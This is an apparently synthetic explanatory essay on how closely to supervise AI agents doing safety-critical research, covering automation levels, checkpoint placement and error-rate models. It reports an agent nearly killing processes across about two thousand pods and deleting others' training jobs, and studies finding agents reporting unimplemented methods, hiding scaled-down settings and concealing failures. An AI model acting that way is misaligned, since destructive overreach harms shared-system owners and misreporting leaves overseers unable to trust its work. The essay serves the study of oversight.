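# How closely to supervise AI agents that do safety-critical research

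## What it means to supervise an AI research agent

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a research project by itself. It designs experiments, writes and runs code, reads the output and reports the findings. A run is one such project, or one continuous stretch of it, and can last hours or days. Nobody can watch a whole run, so somebody has to choose which parts a person looks at, how often, and when that person steps in.

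How closely to supervise agents matters more as AI companies hand their own research to them. Campbell reported in September that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with AI's share of the research and the use of computing power. Some of the delegated work is safety research. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend.

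### From question to written result

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive, and has agreed to adopt the method if deception falls by half. An AI agent reads earlier work and proposes a plan. It writes 800 test questions that give the model some reason to mislead the user, and records the answers. It launches a training job on computers shared with other projects, puts the same questions to the trained model, and has a second model grade every answer as honest or deceptive. It compares the rates of deception before and after training, draws the charts and writes the report. It also makes hundreds of small choices that may not appear in the report, such as which answers to throw out or what to do when a job crashes halfway.

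An AI agent's research is safety-critical if people will rely on the result to judge whether a system is safe or, whatever the topic, if the agent's actions can damage shared systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (bundles of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

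A consequential error is one that would change the research conclusion or cause damage if nobody corrected it. Damage and wrong conclusions call for different kinds of attention. Someone who reads an agent's commands one at a time has a fair chance of noticing a mass deletion, but will probably miss a bad grading rule, because the command that starts the grader looks the same whether the rule is good or bad.

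### Supervisory control

Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before language models existed. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, but does not do the work by hand. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described it as two loops. In the inner loop, a computer acts on some process and reads the effect. In the outer loop, a person reads the computer's display and gives the computer new subgoals. A delay or a narrow communication channel often separates the loops.

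The picture fits a research agent well. Each pass through its inner loop (run a command, read the output, run the next command) can take seconds, while the outer loop runs only when the supervisor has time to review the work. The channel is also narrow, since thousands of lines of output may reach the supervisor as a one-paragraph summary.

Sheridan listed six things a supervisor does: plan the work, teach the machine by giving it commands, monitor it, discover when it has failed or finished, intervene, and learn from the experience. Discussions of AI "oversight" tend to cover only monitoring and intervening. But in the deception run, the supervisor's best chance to stop a bad grading rule may come before any code exists, when the plan can specify how the grader should treat an answer that dodges the question.

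Supervision has changed in two ways since 1984. A plant operator watched gauges connected to the plant, whereas much of what a supervisor knows about an agent comes from the agent's own account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work showing that such accounts can mislead, for example by concealing failures. Supervising was also the plant operator's job, whereas the overseer of an agent, the paper observes, is usually its user, who has a goal of their own and wants the result.

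### Four stages and ten levels

How much of a task a machine does, and how much authority it has to decide, is usually described as a level of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of ten levels for remotely operated underwater machines. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the form that most people now cite. The table paraphrases that form and applies each level to the choice of a grading method in the deception run.

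| Level | Who decides and acts | In the deception run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does everything | The researcher picks and writes the grader |
| 2 | The machine offers a full set of options | The agent lists every grading method it knows |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few | The agent offers a shortlist |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option | The agent recommends one grader |
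| 5 | The machine acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The agent asks, and starts on a "yes" |
| 6 | The machine acts unless the person vetoes in time | The agent starts in ten minutes unless someone objects |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the person | The agent grades, then reports the method |
| 8 | The machine informs the person only on request | The method sits in a log for anyone who asks |
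| 9 | The machine informs the person only if it decides to | The agent mentions the method if it rates it worth mentioning |
| 10 | The machine decides everything and ignores the person | The agent grades, and no one can ask or object |

The 2000 paper's larger contribution was to split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For example, a radar display that highlights two aircraft on converging paths automates much of the analysis but leaves the decision to a person.

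The deception run shows why a single level for the whole task is too coarse. Suppose the supervisor has switched on approval prompts, so the agent must ask permission before every command, which sounds like level 5. The grader marks 200 of the 800 answers as deceptive before training (25%) and 100 after (12.5%). The rate has halved, and the team adopts the method.

But the trained model now refuses to answer 200 of the questions, and the agent wrote a grader that counts a refusal as an honest answer. Of the 600 answers the model did give, 100 were deceptive, or about 17%. The real fall is a third, and by its own rule the team should not have adopted the method. The supervisor approved every command in the run, including the one that started the grader. The agent was at level 5 in carrying out actions but at level 8 or 9 in analysis, because nobody asked about the file that contained the rule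 about refusals.

For air traffic control, Parasuraman and his co-authors favoured high automation of gathering and analysing information, so long as it was reliable, and low automation of risky decisions. That is sensible if the danger lies in the decision. In research, however, the analysis is the product, so automating it heavily hands the agent the part that people will rely on.

Newer scales for AI agents have a similar limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The essay's most useful claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every turn. Still, the supervisor in the example was an approver of commands but, without noticing, barely an observer of the analysis.

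The division of work between person and machine can also change during a task, which is called adaptive automation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple version. In its auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces the approval prompt. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

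### Five choices in place of one level

"How closely should we supervise this agent?" is really five questions, and a team can answer them more or less separately.

A supervisor can review a single command, a plan, a script, a finished experiment or the final report, and this choice determines which errors they can see. It also seems to change how people behave. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run an individual action.

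The check interval is the amount of work an agent does between two review checkpoints, measured in steps or hours. In research, the number of steps is a poor guide to the hours elapsed, because an agent can edit thirty files in a few minutes and then wait half a day for a single training job.

A review can happen on a schedule, at the end of a stage, or in response to an event such as a surprising result or a request to delete something. The agent can also ask for a review, or the supervisor can pick moments at random so that the agent cannot predict them.

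Supervision varies in how deeply someone checks the agent's work. Reading the agent's summary takes a minute, reading the grading script takes longer, and reading fifty graded answers by hand takes longer still. In the deception run, reading the answers would have been the most likely of the three to expose the problem, because refusals marked "honest" are easy to notice when someone looks at them.

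An agent under review can either wait for the reviewer or keep working. If it waits, the run stops until the reviewer has finished, which may not be until morning if the review is needed at night. If it keeps working, it may build on an error that the reviewer has not yet found. Waiting matters most before actions that cannot be undone.

Reviewer time ties the choices together. An hour of attention buys twelve reviews of five minutes or three of twenty, and which is better depends on what a reviewer can find in five minutes. Familiar ways of working turn out to be bundles of these choices, often ones that nobody made deliberately:

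| | Approval prompts | Automatic approval, with interruptions | Overnight run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One action | Whatever is on the screen | The finished work |
| How often | Every action | No fixed interval | Once |
| Trigger | The agent is about to act | The person notices something | The run ends |
| Depth | Usually a glance | Varies | As deep as the morning allows |
| Agent waits? | Yes | No | It has already finished |

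According to Anthropic, research agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight to improve scores on the company's evaluations, and by morning they hand over finished code changes for review.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API that other companies' software uses to call Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

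More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still supervising it. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent mid-work in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Both can be true because approving and interrupting are ways to stop a bad action at different moments. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, but once they switch the prompts off, they can only interrupt. Interruptions should therefore rise as more people switch the prompts off, even if nobody becomes more watchful. Anthropic goes further and reads the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, perhaps by people with better instincts for when to step in.

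That may be right, but the numbers support it only weakly. The Decoder, a news site, read the same study as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often, and at a rate of 9% they still leave about nine turns in ten uninterrupted. The rate is also per turn, and turns vary in length. To use invented lengths, a newcomer who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns steps in three times per hour of agent work, while a veteran who interrupts 9% of three-minute turns steps in less than twice. Experienced users plausibly do let the agent work longer per turn. The users also differ in more than experience. The curves cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Most importantly, a count of interruptions leaves out the errors that people missed, so it cannot be used to distinguish good supervision from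 bad.

Other figures in the study are less reassuring. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the agent's actions through the developer interface had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Inside the company, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could have fallen because the agent got better or because people stopped paying attention. The doubled success rate favours the first explanation for tasks where success is easy to recognise.

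*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) measures the division of labour more directly. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. One prompt led to around 10 actions on average, about 5 for users whom the model rated as novices and 12 for those it rated as experts. So people who know the subject delegate more per instruction, deciding what to do and leaving the agent to decide how. Planning and execution are harder to separate in research, where whether a refusal counts as honest looks like a detail of execution, yet it decided the result.

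By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. That is a share of all sessions, so it does not extend the February curve. The same month, Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces the permission prompts with a classifier, the default for new sessions on its main subscription plans. The February figures therefore describe how people responded to a default that most new users no longer see. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and writing a grading script with a bad rule is none of these. This kind of automation can do much of the work of preventing damage without reducing the need for people to catch wrong conclusions.

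All of this evidence comes from one company's product, mostly from software work and mostly from short stretches of work. The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. A research run can last many times that.

### The deception run in numbers

To compare the drawbacks of these choices, we can assume that the deception run takes 12 hours of agent work, that the agent makes one consequential error per 20 hours of work on average, and that a review takes a person 20 minutes. All three numbers are illustrative, not measured, and real agents and reviewers will differ from them, possibly by a lot.

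At that rate, a run contains 12/20 = 0.6 consequential errors on average. Reviewing after every hour of work means 12 reviews and four hours of a person's time. If the agent waits for each review and the reviewer is always ready, the run takes 16 hours instead of 12. Reviewing every three hours means four reviews and 80 minutes of the person's time. A single review at the end takes 20 minutes, but if the agent wrote the bad grading rule in the second hour, about ten hours of work will depend on it by then.

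## Deciding which steps of the research need a human check

A team that can review a 12-hour run only three or four times has to decide where to put those reviews. Some decisions in a run matter far more than others, so spacing the reviews evenly is simple but may miss the important ones. In the deception run, one rule in a grading script determined whether the team adopted the training method, and most of the agent's other choices hardly mattered.

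Food manufacturers face the same problem and use a routine called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A factory goes through every step of its process and picks out the critical control points. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Good Hygiene Practices (GHP) and HACCP Toolbox for Food Safety* (2023) defines these as steps where the factory can apply control and where control is essential to keeping a hazard out or reducing it to an acceptable level. Under the decision tree in Campden BRI's *HACCP* (2009), a step is not a critical control point if a later step will deal with the hazard. For example, bacteria on raw chicken matter less on delivery if the factory will cook the chicken.

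### Four questions about each decision

To do the same for a research run, start by listing its decisions. The agent's plan supplies most of them, but plans tend to leave out what happens when a job crashes or an answer fits no category. It helps to have the agent log every choice that another competent researcher might have made differently. Then ask four questions about each entry:

1. If the decision is wrong and nobody notices, how much harm follows?
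2. Can the team undo it, and how much work would they have to repeat?
3. Will a later step reveal the error before anyone relies on the result?
4. Does a person know something relevant that the agent does not?

Decisions that can do little harm need no check. If the harm is serious and the team cannot undo it, the agent has to wait for a check before going ahead. If the harm is serious but reversible, and a later step will reveal the error, the team can rely on that step instead. For serious, reversible errors that no later step will reveal, the fourth question matters most. A supervisor who knows what the team means by "deception" can settle in a minute something the agent can only guess at. But if the supervisor knows no more than the agent, a quick look will add little, and the time would be better spent on a test, such as a second grader that someone writes independently.

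Here are the answers for some of the decisions in the deception run.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the team undo it? | Would a later step reveal it? | What a person may know | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the 800 test questions | Wrong conclusion | Yes, by repeating most of the run | Probably not | Which kinds of deception worry the team | A person reads the plan before the agent starts |
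| Grading refusals and evasive answers | Wrong conclusion | Yes, by regrading | No, the totals look normal | What the team counts as honest | A person reads the rule in the plan, then a sample of graded answers |
| Discarding some answers | Wrong conclusion | Yes, if the agent keeps them | Only if something compares the counts | Little | Software compares the counts |
| Shrinking the training job after a crash | Wrong conclusion | Yes, by retraining | The logs show it, the report may not | Whether the smaller job still answers the question | Software compares plan and logs, and alerts a person if they differ |
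| Stopping or deleting jobs on shared computers | Damage | Often not | Yes, but too late | Who owns the jobs | Software blocks it, or the agent asks first |
| Writing the code that draws the charts | Usually a short delay | Yes | Usually, the code crashes or the chart looks wrong | Nothing | None |
| Concluding that deception has halved | The team adopts a weaker method than it thinks | Yes, until the team relies on the method | Perhaps only after release | How the team will use the result | A person reads the report with the graded answers to hand |

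The three planned human checks cover the plan, a sample of graded answers after training, and the conclusion. At 20 minutes each, they take one hour in total, compared with four hours if a person reviewed the work after every hour.

The second check, reading the trained model's answers, is there because the first, reading the plan, can easily fail. The model only starts refusing questions after training, so someone reading the plan would have to predict the refusals, which is harder than noticing them in the answers. A quarter of the trained model's answers are refusals, so ten answers picked at random will include at least one about 94% of the time.

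Developers of research agents already choose checkpoints deliberately, though some of their choices meet this standard better than others. *NORA* (2026) describes an agent for spatial data science that pauses at nine points. One pause comes before the agent falls back on synthetic data. This check is worthwhile because invented data can produce tidy results that no later step contradicts. At another pause, a person must approve the rendering of certain diagrams. That check is probably unnecessary under the four questions, because a bad diagram is easy to spot and redraw.

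### Actions that cause damage

For harmful actions, the second question matters most. In the near miss at Anthropic, when Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, a later step would certainly have revealed the mistake, because the owners of the training jobs would have noticed them stop. By then the computing time would have been lost, so only a check before the action could have prevented the loss.

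Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a classifier instead of a person to check an agent's actions. Whether an action is checked depends on what it can change. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because version control (software that keeps earlier copies) lets someone restore them. Shell commands, actions outside the project and most other actions go to the classifier.

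The classifier's weakness is the fourth question. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The company's incident log shows how this can happen. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. It was guessing, although the user knew which job was theirs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

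A team can also replace the agent's judgment with a fixed rule. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on a research agent for materials science, lists one such rule among the human interventions in its case study. The agent may stop a process only by its exact ID number and only within the agent's own working directory, and it may not stop anything on shared graphics processors. With a rule like this, no one has to be available overnight to refuse a mass deletion.

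In its governance framework for AI agents, the Singapore regulator IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". This is good advice for preventing damage, but it would not have led a human to check the grading script, because the agent could have rewritten the script at any time.

### Conclusions that only a person can judge

Being able to undo a wrong conclusion offers little protection, because people don't undo results they believe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why some wrong conclusions are likely to survive review. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have a clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, and experts may disagree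 about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise (most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus). The dangerous ones, which they call hard to supervise, are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Their main argument is that training tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Developers train agents partly on human approval, and an error lowers approval only if reviewers notice it. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors of a kind reviewers notice and 50 of a kind they don't, and training removes nine-tenths of the first kind. Of the 55 errors left, 50 (91%) are ones that reviewers miss. The research has improved, but a reviewer who finds only the other five may well conclude that it has almost no errors.

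Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that.

In many sciences, later work would correct such errors, as when experiments eventually led physicists to give up the luminiferous aether. Alignment research can rely less on later correction, because the decisive test of a safety assessment is to release the system, and if the assessment was too optimistic, the release may cause harm.

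Errors can also arise when someone combines the evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. All ten would mislead about one time in ten million if those chances were independent, but one time in five if every study depended on the same assumption and it had a 20% chance of being false. Reviewing the studies one by one would not expose the difference, so a team that plans to combine results should add that step to its list of decisions.

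This argument is hard to use for placing human checks, because handing a task to a human doesn't solve the problem if human judgement on that task is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and conclude that developers must find ways to train agents that do such tasks reliably. They also think it may help to break a hard judgement into parts, provided that people can judge the parts better than the whole. Supervisors can do this now. For example, it is hard to judge whether an evaluation is valid, but most people on the team could say in seconds whether a refusal should count as an honest answer. The argument is also mainly about agents more capable than today's. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of the errors current models make are still relatively easy to catch.

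In *Three types of automated alignment work*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) offers a quick way to find the fuzzy steps. He separates empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular system more aligned). Designing benchmarks and metrics usually happens alongside the experiments, but he counts it as conceptual because automating it poses the same problem as automating other conceptual research, the lack of a clear signal of progress. By this division, launching the training job in the deception run is empirical work and deciding what counts as deception is conceptual. The grading script contains both, which is why it looked like routine code. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly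 cautions that success on public benchmarks and automated audits may not carry over to hard-to-supervise research.

### Errors already on record in the run

A reviewer can catch many of the wrong conclusions agents reach today without fine judgement. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. They then used another AI agent, calibrated against human experts, to search the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent diagnosed a critical problem in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In 72.1%, the report described a method that the code did not implement. The run's own files usually contained the evidence against a claim.

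That seems to answer Bowkis and colleagues only in part. The judging agent had to support each finding with a log line, a file or a number, so it would tend to miss errors that leave no such trace. The 82.5% also belongs to a group of failures that Fei and colleagues treat as less certain, because human annotators find them harder to agree on.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit in a more controlled test. It uses pairs of industrial data-analysis tasks that involve the same decision but different data, so that a preliminary check passes in one and fails in the other. The check might be whether a gauge is accurate enough for its measurements to be worth analysing. Across 13 models, agents took the right route 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, the agent correctly computed the failing check and then ran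 the analysis that the check had ruled out.

The 19% comes from strict scoring, which penalises a forbidden analysis even if the report never uses it. Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that in 47% of those with a failed check, the agent acted on the invalid evidence. Telling agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them when a check failed, but made them do worse when it passed. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 23% to 79% on failed checks and fell from 82% to 67% on passed checks.

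Unlike heat, which kills the bacteria in chicken whether or not anyone is paying attention, a diagnostic test only produces a number, and an agent may continue after a bad result. A "yes" to the third question should therefore count only if something outside the agent will halt the run when the test fails. A few lines of software can often do this.

A person reviewing the work needs to see more than the final report. In *Beyond Execution* (2026), agents trying to reproduce published experiments scaled down settings such as the batch size or the number of training passes in 6 of 30 runs, and left the change out of the final report. A reviewer can't find such a change by reading a report that doesn't mention it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well an AI classifier could spot three faults: test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the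 most favourable of many results. The classifier was 45% to 54% accurate when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 70% to 80% accurate when also given the logs and code. People may do better or worse than the classifier.

### Seven schedules of human input

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on where to put checkpoints in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their system takes a machine-learning topic through 23 stages, from the first literature search to a finished paper. They ran ten topics under seven schedules of human input, scored the papers from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 5 or more as acceptance. The mean scores and acceptance rates exclude invalid runs, which broke down before producing a usable paper.

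| Schedule | Where the input came | Valid runs | Mean quality | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25.0% |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% |
| CoPilot | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, result analysis, draft, final quality check | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
| Thorough | The ends of eight phases | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% |
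| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted human input at important decisions works better than either full autonomy or approval of every step. Their two half-schedules suggest why CoPilot might need all six of its checkpoints.

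Early input made experiments feasible. On one topic, the agent had planned to test 240 combinations of settings, and the early advice cut that to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still end in exaggerated claims, and early input alone raised the mean score by only 0.25. Late input corrected claims that went beyond the measurements. It produced some of the best individual papers, but it could not help a run whose experiment had produced no usable data. The deception run needs both early and late checks for much the same reason, since reading the plan improves the test and reading the graded answers shows what the test measured.

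### Eight identical results

T10, one of the ten topics, shows how a faulty result can pass automatic checks. The task was to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data. In the Full-Auto run, the agent planned eight methods, and all eight came out with zero bias and zero variance. The system still wrote the paper, which scored 4.0. Its numerical check compares each number in a draft with the logged measurements, and the zeros passed because the code had produced them.

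The CoPilot run compared nine procedures, found real differences between them and scored 8.0. Its scripted expert had told the system to make sure the methods gave different results, keep the slowest method within the time budget and claim only what was in the logs.

The numbers in the deception run would pass the same check, because the grader produced them. Checking figures against logs catches made-up figures but doesn't show whether the figures answer the question.

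Still, T10 is a weak example of an error that only a person could find. Another automatic checker in the Full-Auto run flagged the identical conditions and warned about the zero variance, but the run continued. A rule that halted the run on that warning would have stopped the paper, although the experiment would still have needed repair.

### Was it the timing or the advice?

The headline comparison, 7.27 for six checkpoints against 5.19 for all 23 stages, is less solid than it looks, partly because the number of interventions is unclear. The results table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot can also pause when the system's uncertainty is high, which may explain some of the discrepancy. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* says that about 15 of the 23 stages run automatically in this mode, which would leave around eight, matching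 neither CoPilot figure. If 19 and 29 are right, the experiment compared many interventions with somewhat more, and provides little evidence about a handful of well-placed checks.

Leaving out invalid runs also inflates CoPilot's mean score, because CoPilot had invalid runs on two topics and Step-by-Step had none. If every invalid run gets the lowest score, 1, CoPilot's mean drops to 6.02 and its lead over Step-by-Step shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 2.16 on matched topics, but that comparison also leaves out the two topics on which CoPilot produced no valid paper.

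Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers, Step-by-Step five and Full-Auto two. If two schedules were equally good, chance would give the first a lead of seven to two or better about 3% of the time, and a lead of seven to five or better about a third of the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that CoPilot's input helped, but much weaker evidence that it beat Step-by-Step's approval of every stage.

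Other results in the paper suggest that luck plays a large part. In a separate test without human input, Liu and colleagues ran each topic three times and kept the best result. This selection alone raised the mean score by about 1.6 points, from 4.03 to 5.62. Post-Experiment also had fewer valid runs than Full-Auto (six against eight). But the two schedules are identical until the results are in, and most invalid runs failed because earlier stages hadn't produced usable results. Chance is therefore a simpler explanation for the difference than late advice, though late advice could have caused a run or two to fail.

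The scoring may not be fully independent of the input either. For T10, the paper labels the scores as coming from the system's own quality check at stage 20, where CoPilot's script also supplies advice. This overlap can't explain CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step, which also covers stage 20, but it could inflate both scores relative to Full-Auto's.

The "expert" input is the most puzzling feature. No person took part during the runs. Scripts injected the input at fixed stages, as *Agon* (2026), a description of another research system, also points out. Liu and colleagues state that each schedule delivered the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered every stage, so it should have received everything that CoPilot received at its six main checkpoints, plus a series of bare approvals. It is unclear why the extra approvals would lower the score by two points.

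Liu and colleagues answer that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". That would be plausible with a human reviewer, because someone who has clicked "approve" fifteen times may skim the sixteenth request, but these approvals came from a script, whose attention doesn't lapse. The approvals may have confused the system in some way, but it is at least as likely that CoPilot received additional advice at its extra pauses or was lucky.

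The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the advice's timing from that of its content. Advice on design always arrived at the design stage and advice on claims always arrived late, so a difference between schedules could come from timing or content. In T10, the scripted advice was to look for the fault that ruined the unsupervised run, and a warning that specific might have helped at several stages. Researchers would have to give the same advice at different stages to isolate timing. Isolating content would require comparing real advice with a bare approval at the same stage, with enough reruns of each topic to average out chance differences.

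In *PaperClaw* (2026), an autonomous run and a run with continuous human feedback both scored 7.0, while another autonomous run that stalled before measuring anything scored 3.0. There were very few runs, and they covered different topics. But if the pattern holds, much of a checkpoint's value comes from finding runs that have gone wrong, and most reviews of runs that are going well will change very little.

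## Estimating how fast an agent's errors arise and spread

If reviews are useful mainly on runs that have gone wrong, a supervisor needs to know how often runs go wrong and how much work an error spoils before someone finds it. A team can estimate both, but the estimates depend on assumptions that are easy to get wrong.

### A constant error rate

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to make a consequential error in any hour of a run. The average number of these errors per hour is λ (lambda). The deception run has one error per 20 hours, so its λ is 0.05.

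If an agent makes λ errors per hour on average, we can find the chance that t hours of work contain no error by dividing the time into n short slices. The probability that a slice contains an error is about λt/n, so the probability that no slice does is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). For a 12-hour run with λ = 0.05, that is e^(−0.6), or 55%. This means 45% of runs contain at least one error, and about one run in eight contains two or more.

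The formula can also be solved for time. The probability that a stretch of work contains no errors falls to p after −ln(p)/λ hours. In the deception run, it falls to 99% after 12 minutes and to 50% after about 14 hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same formula to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a person. Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, and Ord found that he could model this decline by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. His model fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. On this model, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the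 length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks.

Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent has to get every one right. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

His half-life can't simply replace λ in the deception run. He measures a task by the time a person would need, while METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A research agent may also spend hours waiting for a training job, during which it has few chances to make a mistake. And METR counts a failure when an agent's result fails a test, which would miss many of the errors that should worry a supervisor.

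### Why a 50% horizon says little about safety

METR reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

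Horizons this long are hard to measure because there are few long tasks, and METR mostly has to estimate how long they would take people. Even in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A supervisor of safety research needs to know what length of task an agent will almost certainly complete correctly, and the 50% horizon barely constrains that. The table gives the task lengths for higher success rates, assuming a 50% horizon of 40 hours. One column assumes a constant failure rate. The other uses a Weibull curve, a generalisation that lets the rate change during a task. Its shape parameter is k = 0.6, which Ord describes as typical of AI agents and which means the failure rate falls over time.

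| Success rate required | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, falling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

We can't tell from the data which curve to use. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. It calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

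An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent always fails at a team's project, the team can't learn that from the average, and running the agent again won't help.

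METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. For the November update METR added some tasks that call for judgement, and Faisal reports that in one of them models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Designing an evaluation is also a large part of the deception run.

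Figures from inside the AI companies are lower as well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that the 80% horizon estimated from METR's chart is 33 times higher than the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times higher than the one from Google's. He had to convert scores on a different capability index into METR horizons, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But even if they were ten times too high, a gap of about three or four times would remain.

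### Does the rate change during a run?

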